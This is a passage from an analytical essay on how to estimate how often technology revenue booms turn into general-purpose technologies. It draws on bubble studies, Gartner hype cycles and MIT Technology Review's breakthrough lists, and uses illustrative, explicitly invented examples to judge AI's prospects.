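Suppose that one researcher finds 40 booms in trade directories, another finds 30 in old newspapers, and 12 booms are on both lists. The first list then includes 12 of the 30 booms on the second, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all booms, there are 100 in total:

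40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together name 58 different booms (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

Because the estimate is based on only 12 shared cases, its margin of error is roughly 30 booms in either direction, even if all the assumptions hold. Clerical mistakes add to the error. One list may use a brand name and the other a general term for the same product, and overlooking a single such match would raise the estimate from 100 to 109.

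A more serious problem is that the method assumes a boom on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Famous booms violate this assumption because directories, newspapers and historians all tend to include them, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The same happens when the compilers of both lists read the same books. But if one list covered mainly household goods and the other mainly machinery, few booms would appear on both, and the estimate would be too high.

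The next table uses an invented history to show how misleading a total of 100 could be. In it, there were 140 booms, and 20 of them produced a general-purpose technology. The two lists are the same size as before and still share 12 booms, but each is much more likely to include a given success than a given failure.

| | Successes | Failures | All booms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 120 | 140 |
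| On the first list | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| On the second list | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| On both lists | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| On at least one list | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Two-list estimate | 20 | 120 | 100 |

A single calculation for all booms still gives 100, which is 40 too few. Calculating successes and failures separately gives the correct totals of 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 successes and 24 × 20 / 4 = 120 failures. Successes are 31% of the booms on the lists but only 14% of all booms, so a base rate taken from the lists would be too high.

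Separate estimates work perfectly here because every failure had the same chance of being on a given list. Some real failures are easier to find than others, so a separate estimate of them would usually be too low. The estimate of successes would be off by less, because most successes are already on a list. The resulting base rate would still tend to be too high, but by less than one based only on the 58 known cases.

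Splitting the data also leaves only four failures on both lists. With three shared failures, the estimate would be 160 failures, and with five it would be 96. If the lists shared none, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

### What a third list adds

A third list lets a researcher test the assumption that the first two are independent. Suppose that in the same invented history, a researcher finds 40 booms, 10 successes and 30 failures, in bankruptcy records and company prospectuses. Fourteen of the 40 are also on the first list, 10 are on the second, and 5 are on both. The number of known booms rises from 58 to 79.

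The third list contains a known number of booms, 40, so the researcher can use it to test the two-list method. For the booms on this list, the method gives 14 × 10 / 5 = 28, which is too low because the first two lists overlap too much. The estimate of 100 is therefore probably too low as well. The researcher can run this test without knowing which booms succeeded, which is useful when some outcomes are disputed.

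Deciding how far to correct the estimate is harder. If the method is wrong by the same proportion for all booms as for those on the third list, the total is 100 × 40 / 28, or about 143. Another common assumption, that the first two lists are as strongly associated among booms missing from the third list as among those on it, gives about 161. The true number is 140, so both corrections improve on the original estimate, but the second is 21 too high. Data from the three lists can't show which assumption is better, because that depends on the booms that are on none of them, so a careful researcher would report both results.

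The best protection against missing cases is to choose sources with different gaps. Two histories of technology are probably both skewed towards inventions that changed the world. A trade directory and a set of bankruptcy records are less likely to be skewed towards the same booms.

Some cases have no chance of appearing in any source, so adding more lists cannot reveal them. Kestemont and colleagues had to leave out stories that people only told aloud. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), another study of lost music, points out that nobody can know a missing item ever existed if no other record mentions it. The same is true of a product that sold briefly in one region, through small traders who kept no accounts. Such booms matter less for judging AI, though, because hardly any would have been large enough to compare with it. The failures most worth finding were big news for a few years, and some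 newspaper or directory probably recorded most of them.

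## Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample of 88 technologies

Research on technological bubbles usually starts with the famous ones. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) studied both technologies that had bubbles and technologies that never did. They compare the usual approach to planning a racehorse's diet by studying only champions. If every champion ate more oats than vegetables, oats might seem to make horses fast, but the horses that finished last may have eaten the same diet.

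Goldfarb and Kirsch, two business professors, studied share prices, so their results cannot supply a base rate for revenue booms. But they had to choose their technologies independently of the outcome they were studying, and anyone counting revenue booms has to do the same.

### Choosing and classifying the technologies

Goldfarb and Kirsch needed a sample of technologies that could have had a bubble, whether or not one occurred. They drew it from the literature on long waves, a theory that economies speed up and slow down over several decades as major innovations spread. Economists had picked those innovations to explain growth, so share prices had little influence on the selection. The sample has 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, including the telephone, insulin, the transistor and the hovercraft.

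For each technology, Goldfarb and Kirsch read histories and newspapers from the time to find out how investors thought anyone would make money from it. Share prices were harder to find because no database covered the whole period. For the early telephone companies, they rebuilt a price index from old Boston newspapers.

Goldfarb and Kirsch use "boom and bust" for any large rise in prices followed by a large fall, and "bubble" only for cases in which investors were fooled. A fall in price does not prove that investors were fooled, because they may have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. In practice, they call a boom and bust a bubble if many inexperienced investors bought in and a story about the technology's future was popular at the time.

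Some cases are easy to classify, such as the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), whose shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929 and were down to $15 in 1932. The telephone is harder to classify. In 1879 the National Bell Telephone Company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100, but after it settled a dispute with its most powerful rival, Western Union, it sold the last of them for $600. Shares in its successor rose from $145 in 1881 to $296 in 1883, fell to $150 in 1884, and then recovered to more than $200. Goldfarb and Kirsch ask whether to call this a bubble. The settlement was a good reason to pay more, and there is little sign of a crowd of novice investors, since twelve people owned more than half of National Bell's shares.

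Because of cases like this, Goldfarb and Kirsch measure speculation by degree, which they call "frothiness". They find a boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and none in the laser, polyester or insulin, although insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children. They summarize their overall result in the introduction, writing that some major innovations had bubbles and others did not, but they give no total there.

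### Four causes, and a test on 30 newer technologies

Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that four conditions make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from making sets, building transmitters or running stations, so investors could find a reason to back any of them. The second is the presence of "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology and whose shares the public can buy. The third is a good story, which a dramatic event can spread. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aircraft and airline companies sold shares to the public. Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, was much harder to tell stories about. The fourth is a supply of novice investors.

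Two of these conditions, novices and stories, are also part of the definition of a bubble. A boom and bust without them does not count as a bubble, so they will be associated with bubbles even if they have no effect on prices. A fairer test would be whether they predict booms and busts, which Goldfarb and Kirsch define by prices alone.

A pattern may also fit the 58 cases by luck. If researchers test 20 irrelevant factors, each with a 5% chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one will appear to matter is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To guard against this, Goldfarb and Kirsch settled on their four factors using the first 58 technologies, then applied them unchanged to 30 more recent ones, such as the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, bringing the total to 88.

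In their book, Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the four conditions as neither necessary nor sufficient for a bubble, and discuss technologies that should have had one by their account but did not. The book's publicity is less cautious. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) claims that the conditions helped to separate wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking "in every instance". The test was also not blind, because anyone judging in 2019 how uncertain the internet business looked in 1998 already knew about the dot-com crash. Still, Goldfarb and Kirsch fixed the factors beforehand, which few historical studies do, and this removed one way of making the theory fit.

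### Arc lighting in Cleveland and London

The same technology can have a bubble in one place and none in another. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps, which produce light by passing a current across a gap between two carbon rods. Newspapers covered it widely, and many people concluded that electric lighting was inevitable. But nobody yet knew how to make money from it. Electricity meters did not exist, and it was unclear whether companies would charge by the lamp, by the amount of power or by subscription.

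Cleveland therefore had the uncertainty and the story, but ordinary people could hardly buy the shares, because wealthy local businessmen who knew Brush financed his company and mostly kept their holdings. Promoters made perhaps forty attempts to raise money for dubious lighting companies in the city, apparently with little success.

In London the Anglo-American Brush company sold regional rights to smaller firms, known as "little Brushes", whose shares traded freely. Investors put £7 million into British electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. Over three days in mid-May, the parent company lost £600,000 in market value.

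Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference largely to the stock exchanges. The London exchange listed any security people wanted to trade, and traders settled accounts only once a fortnight, so they could buy shares they could not yet afford. The New York exchange listed fewer companies, mostly large ones, and required settlement the next day. Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge that comparing two cities cannot prove the point, since London and Cleveland differed in many other ways. But both cities had the same technology, so its merits cannot explain why only one had a bubble.

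The bubble did not predict success. Parliament later passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting, partly in reaction to the crash and partly under pressure from gas companies. London went without electric lighting well into the 1890s, while New York and Paris had it. Someone who studied only London might record a failed boom, and someone who studied only Cleveland would record no boom, but electricity became a general-purpose technology in both Britain and the United States.

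A list of revenue booms therefore needs a rule for counting countries as well as technologies. If each country counts separately, electric lighting could supply a dozen booms, all with the same eventual outcome, and the sample would look much larger than it is. Counting each technology once worldwide avoids this, but slow growth elsewhere may then hide a boom in one country. For comparison with AI, which companies sell almost everywhere, worldwide sales are probably the better measure where records allow.

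### A bubble rate of 73%

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of them, which must be 37. If the 51 were a random sample of major innovations, the margin of error would run from about 59% to 83%.

In *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a release from the journal publisher INFORMS, Alina Sorescu criticises earlier researchers for identifying bubbles by looking back over price movements. Her team instead applied statistical tests to the share prices of each innovation's parent firms, the companies that brought it to market, in the years after it went on sale.

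The best-known tests of this kind start from the assumption that a share price follows a random walk, so that past rises do not help to predict the next one. They then look for periods of explosive growth, in which the price rises faster the higher it has already gone. If *p* is the price's distance above its starting level, a simple version is

*p* this month = *δ* × *p* last month + a random shock.

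In a random walk *δ* equals 1, and in explosive growth it is greater than 1. If *δ* is 1.03, a price $10 above its starting level will on average be about $14 above it after one year and $59 above it after five. Researchers repeat the calculation over many overlapping periods because a boom and the crash that follows can cancel out over a longer period.

Such a test applies the same rule to railways and to software, which a historian reading price charts may not do. Chance alone cannot explain the result, since 51 tests with a 5% false alarm rate would falsely detect only two or three bubbles if there were none. But a price can also rise explosively because a company's prospects are improving at an increasing rate, as one would expect while a general-purpose technology is spreading. The test cannot distinguish this from speculation, so the 73% rate may include some price rises that the technology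 justified.

Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* shows how a technology's success could lead to a boom and bust in share prices. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. If the whole economy adopts it, owning other companies no longer protects them, so they pay less for shares to make up for the risk. In hindsight the rise and fall look like a bubble, although nobody could have predicted the fall. They find support for this in the prices of railroad shares before the American Civil War and of internet shares around 2000. If they are right, technologies that spread widely will tend to show a boom and bust even when investors behave sensibly.

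Sorescu and colleagues also found larger bubbles for innovations that were more radical, attracted more public attention, or had indirect network effects, meaning that other companies' products made them more valuable, as apps did for the smartphone. Radical novelty and follow-on products are typical of general-purpose technologies, so the size of a price boom may be weak evidence of a technology's importance. Public attention isn't evidence of importance, since a useless product can also attract it.

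The parent firms' shares outperformed the market from the start of the bubble to its end, even counting the crash. Sorescu and colleagues take this as a sign that the innovations added value. They may be right about these innovations, but survivorship bias applies here too, since investors who backed forgotten innovations probably did worse.

The choice of innovations also depends on how important an innovation must be to count. An earlier version of the study, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), used only 16 "epochal" innovations, less than a third as many as the final version. A list of general-purpose technologies would be shorter than either under most definitions.

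### Why the 73% cannot be turned around

Even if 73% of important technologies had a boom, a booming technology doesn't necessarily have a 73% chance of being important. The two probabilities can be very different. For example, most professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play professional basketball.

To calculate the share of booms that involved important technologies from the share of important technologies that boomed, we need to know how many unimportant technologies there were and how many of them boomed. If a period produced 50 important innovations and 500 minor ones, and 73% of the important ones boomed, they would account for 36.5 booms on average. The share of all booms that involved important innovations would then depend on how many of the 500 minor ones boomed.

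| Share of minor innovations that boom | Minor booms | Important booms | Share of booms that are important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 36.5 | 88% |
| 5% | 25 | 36.5 | 59% |
| 20% | 100 | 36.5 | 27% |
| 73% | 365 | 36.5 | 9% |

In the last row, minor innovations boom as often as important ones, so a boom is no evidence that an innovation is important. The 9% is the share of important innovations among all 550.

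The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before we know whether an innovation boomed, the odds that it is important are 50 to 500, or 0.1. A boom multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a boom is for an important innovation than for a minor one. If 5% of minor innovations boom, the ratio is 73/5 = 14.6 and the odds become 1.46, a probability of 59%. If 20% boom, the ratio is 3.65 and the odds become 0.365, a probability of 27%.

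The number of minor innovations matters just as much. If there were 2,000 of them instead of 500, and only 5% boomed, there would again be 100 minor booms and the answer would again be 27%. Sorescu and colleagues supply only the 73%. Studying 5,000 major innovations would have made that figure very precise, but it would not have helped them estimate the other two.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's list has the same limitation, although it includes a few innovations, such as the hovercraft, that never mattered much to the economy. The long-wave economists chose technologies because they considered them major, regardless of whether they had bubbles. Their list is therefore a good sampling frame for studying which major technologies have bubbles, but it is badly biased if used to study how often a bubble leads to a major technology.

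A researcher could get a rough upper limit from either sample by calculating what share of the technologies that had bubbles became general-purpose. Suppose that 5 of Sorescu and colleagues' 37 did, or 14%. The booms missing from the list are mostly minor, and adding 40 that produced no general-purpose technology would lower the share to 5 in 77, or 6%. The limit would hold only if the list left out few booms that did produce one, which seems likely because historians rarely overlook those.

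### Starting from the booms

Other finance researchers have started from booms and followed them forward, which is the right direction for a base rate. William Goetzmann examined 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down*. When prices had at least doubled within three years, the markets later lost all the gains only 10% of the time.

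Goetzmann returned to the question with Otto Manninen and James Tyler in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?* (2026). Using American share prices from 1792 to 2024, they found that bubbles, meaning large booms followed by crashes that wiped out the gains, were extremely rare. Booms did not reliably predict crashes, but they made both large gains and large losses more likely.

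Whole stock markets are steadier than single industries, so a low rate for countries may not apply to technologies. Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied industries whose shares had risen sharply in American data from 1926 to 2014. These industries did not later have unusually low returns on average, but they were substantially more likely to crash. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler found the same pattern when they extended the study to 2024 and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938.

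These results are compatible with the 73% because the studies measure shares of different groups. Sorescu and colleagues began with important innovations and looked for bubbles, while Goetzmann and the others began with price rises and looked for crashes.

The studies that start from booms don't record whether the technology became important, so they don't supply a base rate either. But a study of revenue booms needs the same design, which is to set a threshold for growth, find every case that passed it, including the obscure ones, and then track what happened. It would use sales instead of share prices, and record whether each technology became general-purpose instead of whether there was a crash.

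### Share prices and sales can move separately

A list of bubbles can miss a revenue boom if the technology has no pure play, a publicly traded company whose business is mainly that technology. If a private company or a large, diversified one sells the product, its sales could multiply without visibly affecting share prices. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that many important technologies reached the market this way, so their list of non-bubbles may include several revenue booms.

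Sales at the online toy shop eToys were growing fast but were still small compared with the company's market value. Its chief executive claimed in early 2000 that revenue was rising by 40% a month, which would be a 57-fold increase over a full year. Investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, about 257 times its 1999 sales of $30 million. Its rival Toys "R" Us sold about that much in a single day. eToys shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001. Online toy sales continued and later helped to drive Toys "R" Us into bankruptcy.

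People can keep using a technology after share prices crash. They kept listening to the radio even though RCA's shares did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company earned most of its money from television. Quinn and Turner, in *The Bubble Triangle*, link historical bubbles to railways, bicycles, cars, fibre optics and the internet. All five are still in use, but only some have a good claim to be general-purpose technologies, and the bicycle has almost none.

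Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used more than a million patents to measure part of the gap between prices and results. During bubbles, a new invention raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. The invention also hurt competitors' profits, but their share prices barely moved. Investors seem to have priced several companies as winners in markets that had room for fewer.

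Forecasts of a bubble are therefore about share prices rather than revenue. In 2019, Maryland Today asked Goldfarb whether any new bubbles were forming, and he named machine learning, particularly self-driving cars (*Exploring Bubble Trouble*). AI revenue has soared since, but he may still have been right about share prices, because investors can overpay for a technology that sells well.

Revenue can also be unsustainable, as Moderna's was. In *One AI bubble has already burst*, Rogelberg (2026) reported an economist's warning that soaring AI earnings might not last. At the time, the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 73% higher than a year before.

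### What a study of revenue booms can borrow

Goldfarb and Kirsch took their list of technologies from other researchers before they classified the share prices, which made it harder to add a favourite example or drop one that didn't fit. A study of revenue booms should also fix its list before looking at which technologies became important, ideally by using forecasts written at the time. Whoever then judges their importance should not see the sales figures.

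The data should also include non-events, such as technologies that never boomed. Without them, nobody can tell whether a boom is evidence that a technology will become general-purpose. If 20% of booming technologies became general-purpose and 20% of the others did too, knowing that a technology had boomed would not help predict whether it would become general-purpose. Some of the most important technologies may have grown slowly for decades, as the telephone did compared with a phone app.

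Researchers can adjust the growth rate, period and starting size that define a revenue boom. With only a handful of successes, a small change in the threshold can change the base rate substantially, so a separate test sample would be useful. For example, researchers could choose the definition using booms before 1970, then calculate the rate once for later booms.

With so few cases, a held-out test sample would give an imprecise base rate. If there were 50 booms and 10 successes, holding back a third would leave three or four successes in the test sample, and one more or fewer would change its base rate by about six percentage points. Splitting by date, as Goldfarb and Kirsch roughly did, also makes the result harder to interpret, because a different rate after 1970 might mean that the original threshold fitted the early data by luck or that the economy had changed. The later cases are more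 relevant for judging AI, though, and a threshold that works only for steam-era technologies would be of little use.

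## Lists of promising technologies drawn up in advance

Forecasts published at the time avoid the hindsight in the list that Goldfarb and Kirsch borrowed from economists. In 1995 the research and consulting firm Gartner charted a set of emerging technologies that included object-oriented programming, speech recognition and "emergent computing". Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, is now so common that programmers hardly mention it. Speech recognition took decades to mature, and few people remember emergent computing. A historian writing today would probably leave emergent computing out, but Gartner made its list before the technology had faded.

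Such a list can still be unrepresentative, because its editors may ignore dull products or be unusually good at picking winners. But the list will include many failures that nobody would think to look for now. Two long series available are Gartner's charts and the "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* has named nearly every year since 2001.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the 1995 chart for a one-off report. The chart places each technology on a curve that climbs from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises more gently up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Clients asked for an update the next year, according to Out-Law News, and Gartner has published one every year since. The 2005 chart had 44 entries.

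Gartner says the height of its Hype Cycle curve represents expectations. Its analysts position a technology by looking at stock market activity, media coverage and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. None of these measures sales. A technology can reach the peak before anyone has a usable product to sell, so reaching it is not evidence of a revenue boom.

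The shape of the curve also builds in survivorship bias. David Gerard, a critic of blockchain, traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies would last. Gerard agrees with a reader who noticed that Gartner's single curve follows publicity as far as the trough and practical success after that. Only technologies that succeed have anything to plot on the second half. Anyone who treats the curve as a forecast will therefore expect every slump to end in recovery, and Gerard complains that promoters of blockchain use it this way. Gartner does acknowledge that some innovations "fall off along the way", and its 2018 guide has a category for those that will become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

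### How many technologies complete the cycle

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no review of past hype cycle charts, so he did one himself, as he explains in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to a passage quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he analysed all seventeen emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016 and came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle. Few of the entries went through a recognisable cycle, and the charts failed to identify most of the period's important technologies early on. Mullany thinks the cycle seems familiar because people misremember old predictions as better than they were and forget the technologies that failed.

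In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency and then to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that reach despondency, six in ten never recover. Many others become widely used without a slump.

If both estimates apply to the same 100 technologies, 20 fell into the trough and recovered. Those 20 were 40% of all that fell, so 50 fell and 30 of them did not recover. The other 50 never had a slump. Some of these spread steadily and others presumably never attracted much interest, but the proportions are unknown, so the share of the 100 that became widely used could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

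A 40% chance of recovery is a much better guide to the future of a technology in a slump than a curve that always turns upwards. But recovery here means widespread adoption, which is a far lower standard than becoming a general-purpose technology. If one in ten of the technologies that recovered became general-purpose technologies, a technology in a slump would have a 4% chance of becoming one.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) gives a contrary reading of Gartner's charts. It cites a study of 151 technologies on the charts from 2008 to 2017 as showing that most went through all five stages before widespread acceptance. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, calculated six indexes for the technologies.

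That is hard to reconcile with how long the stages take. Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, and that software for managing customer relationships took about 20. Ten annual charts span only nine years. Gartner elsewhere gives a typical time of three to five years, which would leave room for a full cycle. Even then, the charts are a poor test of the curve, because Gartner's analysts have to put every technology somewhere on it, including any that were never overhyped. Movement along the curve between charts shows that the analysts revised their opinion, which is weaker evidence than finding out whether people use the technology.

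Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover, whether or not the technology has matured or spread.

### Names that vanish from the charts

When a technology's name disappears from Gartner's emerging-technologies chart from one year to the next, the technology may have failed, but Gartner may also have renamed it, merged it into a broader category, decided that it was no longer emerging or moved it to a more specialised chart. Gartner had more than 1,800 profiles on over 100 hype cycles in 2017, and the emerging-technologies chart covered only a small fraction of them (Gartner, 2017).

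Technologies can also appear on the charts late. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, and were never shown at the peak. Anyone relying on the charts alone would conclude that smartphones had skipped the early stages.

Comparing charts therefore only shows which names have disappeared, and somebody has to find out separately what became of each technology. Mullany makes such judgements in his comments on the 1995 chart. He lists emergent computing among the technologies that have "simply disappeared from public consciousness", which is true of the name. But computer scientists used the term for systems, including neural networks, in which complex behaviour arises from many simple parts, and today's AI is based on neural networks. Whether emergent computing failed depends on whether one tracks the name or the methods it covered.

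Such decisions could easily change *The Economist*'s estimate. In the example of 100 technologies, 50 fell into the trough and 30 of them stayed there. If ten of those 30 were selling well under other names, the recovery rate would be 60% instead of 40%.

### Forty breakthroughs, checked against sales

*MIT Technology Review* picks ten technologies a year, consistently asking whether each could "change our lives", according to Duarte and Zhang (2025) in *techno-optimism and the flop*. Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of new technologies, checked the sales of 40 of the picks and found that four had markets of more than $10 billion. The magazine had missed smartphones and cloud computing, which both became far larger than that.

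Funk's check exists in more than one version. Four successes out of 40 technologies is a rate of 10%, but one version uses only 33 technologies because he excluded some of the picks. If all four successes are still among the 33, the rate rises to 12%. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few cases, since 4 in 40 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

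The reason for excluding a technology matters more than the number excluded. Facebook's Timeline, a 2012 pick, was a feature of a free website and had no sales of its own, so leaving it out of a sales count is reasonable. Excluding a technology because nobody has published a sales estimate is riskier. Market analysts seldom track products that hardly anyone buys, so this rule would mostly remove failures and raise the success rate. Where the reason is unclear, it seems best to report the rate with and without the technology.

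Neither rate measures how often revenue booms become general-purpose technologies, because a market can take twenty years to pass $10 billion, and most markets of that size belong to products with a single use. That threshold is also less than a tenth of the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. Funk's result is more useful as a warning that most technologies on the list will drop out once someone checks their sales.

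Checking forecasts against sales also has problems, and the first is deciding what counts as part of the market. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), Funk recalls that the US National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. He compares this with the market for the most-hyped nanotechnologies, graphene and carbon nanotubes, which was well under $5 billion and barely growing. The comparison overstates the gap, because the forecast covered much more than these two materials. Computer chips have parts measured in nanometres, and a definition broad enough to include them would bring in much of the semiconductor industry. The forecast could then look reasonable, although few people use the word "nanotechnology" that broadly.

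Funk also criticises science magazines for predicting essentially the same technology year after year under different names. Such repeats inflate the number of technologies on a list. If five of the 40 picks were the same unsuccessful technology, merging them would leave 36 and raise the success rate from 10% to 11%.

The date of the check can matter much more. The same essay treats AI as overhyped and cites the AI company DeepMind's losses of about $580 million in 2017. Many of the projections Funk criticised may well have been too optimistic for their time. But natural language processing, which lets computers work with ordinary language, was on the magazine's first list in 2001, and a check of its sales in 2019 would have found nothing like the revenue that ChatGPT and Claude bring in today. Duarte and Zhang mention it as a pick that may not have succeeded by itself but became a foundation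 for later breakthroughs.

### The magazine's flops

In January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published an opinion article by Fábio Duarte, who teaches at MIT, about the magazine's own failed picks. MIT's *Flipping Flops* describes the article as a discussion, based on a course Duarte taught with James Scott, of why some of the supposed breakthroughs failed and how to turn such failures around. A discussion of selected flops can explain individual failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires classifying the successes and the doubtful cases.

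Duarte and Zhang had asked for something closer to that the year before. By then the magazine had made 240 picks. It had reassessed its first list, but they thought it had drawn too few lessons for later lists. They wanted it to look for patterns in its mistakes, such as too much faith in drugs that had done well in early trials, or a preference for technologies that would affect its own readers. They did not want it to pick only likely winners. That is good advice for anyone counting failures, since a list of safe choices would contain few of them.

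Past lists of promising technologies have included materials that would heal open wounds instantly (2007), phones with 3D interfaces (2010) and cars that communicate with each other (2015). Many of the picks reportedly never made it out of the laboratory. These were failed predictions rather than failed revenue booms, because customers never spent much on them. Including them in the denominator would make the base rate far too low. The failures that belong there are products that sold very fast and then faded or remained confined to one use.

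Project Loon is harder to classify as a failed prediction. The magazine picked it in 2015 for its promise to bring the internet to remote areas, and Google shut it down in 2021. But Duarte and Zhang note that other companies have since pursued the same goal, most notably Starlink, which uses satellites. The magazine had identified a real need but picked the wrong method of meeting it. This makes little difference to a count of revenue booms, because Loon never had enough sales to qualify and Starlink would have to qualify on its own sales.

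### From candidates to revenue booms

A researcher could gather names from these lists, merge duplicates, and remove entries that nobody could buy. They would then find annual sales for the rest and apply the same test to each, keeping those whose sales grew fast enough, from a large enough base, to count as revenue booms. Only then would someone judge which of the booms produced a general-purpose technology.

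| Stage | Technologies remaining |
|---|---|
| Names on the lists | 240 |
| Distinct technologies that customers could buy | 180 |
| Had a revenue boom | 12 |
| Became general-purpose | 3 |

Of the 12 listed technologies that had revenue booms, 3 became general-purpose technologies, a base rate of 25%. Among all 180 listed technologies, the rate is under 2%. That lower rate would be a poor guide to AI, which already has the revenue that most of the 180 never had.

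The researcher then has to add the booms that the editors did not foresee. Suppose the researcher finds another eight in sales records. If none of them became general-purpose, the base rate falls to 3 in 20, or 15%. If three did, it rises to 6 in 20, or 30%. Leaving out unforeseen booms could therefore make the base rate too high or too low. Editors who want novelty may overlook a slightly better version of an existing machine, which could be a short-lived success or the start of something much larger. *MIT Technology Review* missed two of the largest technology markets of its time. Gartner did list smartphones, though late, so it helps to use both sources. The researcher can also use the overlap between them to estimate roughly how many booms both missed.

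The lists may also influence what they predict. Duarte and Zhang observe that predictions affect how people innovate and invest, so a place on a well-known list might help a technology attract money and become somewhat more successful than similar ones the editors passed over. The effect is probably small for a product that already has billions of dollars in sales, since investors would have noticed it anyway.

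A more serious limitation is that the lists are recent. Gartner's charts, which mostly cover information technology, begin in 1995, and the magazine's lists begin in 2001. It is too early to tell what many of the entries will become, including virtual reality and blockchain, which have both been on Gartner's charts. To study booms with settled outcomes, a researcher would need older predictions, perhaps from the trade press or company prospectuses.

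## Which technologies count as general-purpose, and by when

The base rate requires finding past revenue booms and then judging which of them produced a general-purpose technology. Some lists published by economists name two or three such technologies, while others name two dozen. The judgement also depends on when it is made. Thomas Edison began selling electricity from a central power station in New York in 1882, but ten years later few factories ran on electricity.

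### The list of 24

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" to economics in a 1995 journal article. The usual definition requires wide use, continual improvement and a tendency to prompt further inventions, three characteristics that Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) trace to that article in *General Purpose Technologies*. These characteristics reinforce each other. When computer chips get cheaper, manufacturers find it worthwhile to invent devices that use them, and sales of those devices help pay for better chips.

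The best-known list of general-purpose technologies is in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* (2005), which covers the last 10,000 years. The list has 24 entries, from the domestication of plants through writing, iron, the waterwheel, printing and the steam engine to electricity, the computer and the internet. A few entries, such as the factory system and mass production, are ways of organising work. The book, as quoted in Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, defines a general-purpose technology as a single technology that remains recognisable throughout its life. It has much room for improvement at first, and eventually has wide use, many different uses and many effects on other technologies.

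The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later replaced this definition with six tests. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* applies the tests to electricity, which almost everyone accepts as general-purpose, and to the three-masted sailing ship, which some readers had disputed.

| Test | Electricity | Three-masted sailing ship |
|---|---|---|
| Develops together with the technologies that support it | Generators, transmission lines | Rigging, hulls, navigation |
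| Makes many other inventions possible | Washing machines, computers | Global trade, better marine insurance |
| Some of those inventions transform society | Assembly lines, then cheap cars and suburbs | European colonial empires |
| Has no close substitute | Nothing else can power a computer | Nothing else could cross oceans as well until the iron steamship |
| Has a wide range of applications | Homes, factories, communications | Freight, passengers, war, exploration |
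| Starts crude and keeps improving | Early generators were weak | Early versions grew out of smaller ships |

A technology must meet all six criteria to count as general-purpose. Felt-tip pens have many uses but don't qualify because they also have many substitutes. Hydrogen fuel cells once looked promising, but nobody has made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt.

Bekar and colleagues offer a narrow definition, which requires many different uses, and a broad one, which requires only that most of the economy use the technology. They prefer the broad one, which also includes technologies with a single general function, such as printing and railways. Mokyr (2006), an economic historian who reviewed *Economic Transformations*, found this inconsistent, because the book's list includes ships but leaves out screws, which are in almost every machine. He also distinguished electricity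 and microprocessors, which are used to produce many other goods, from ships and printing presses, which each produce one kind of output with many uses.

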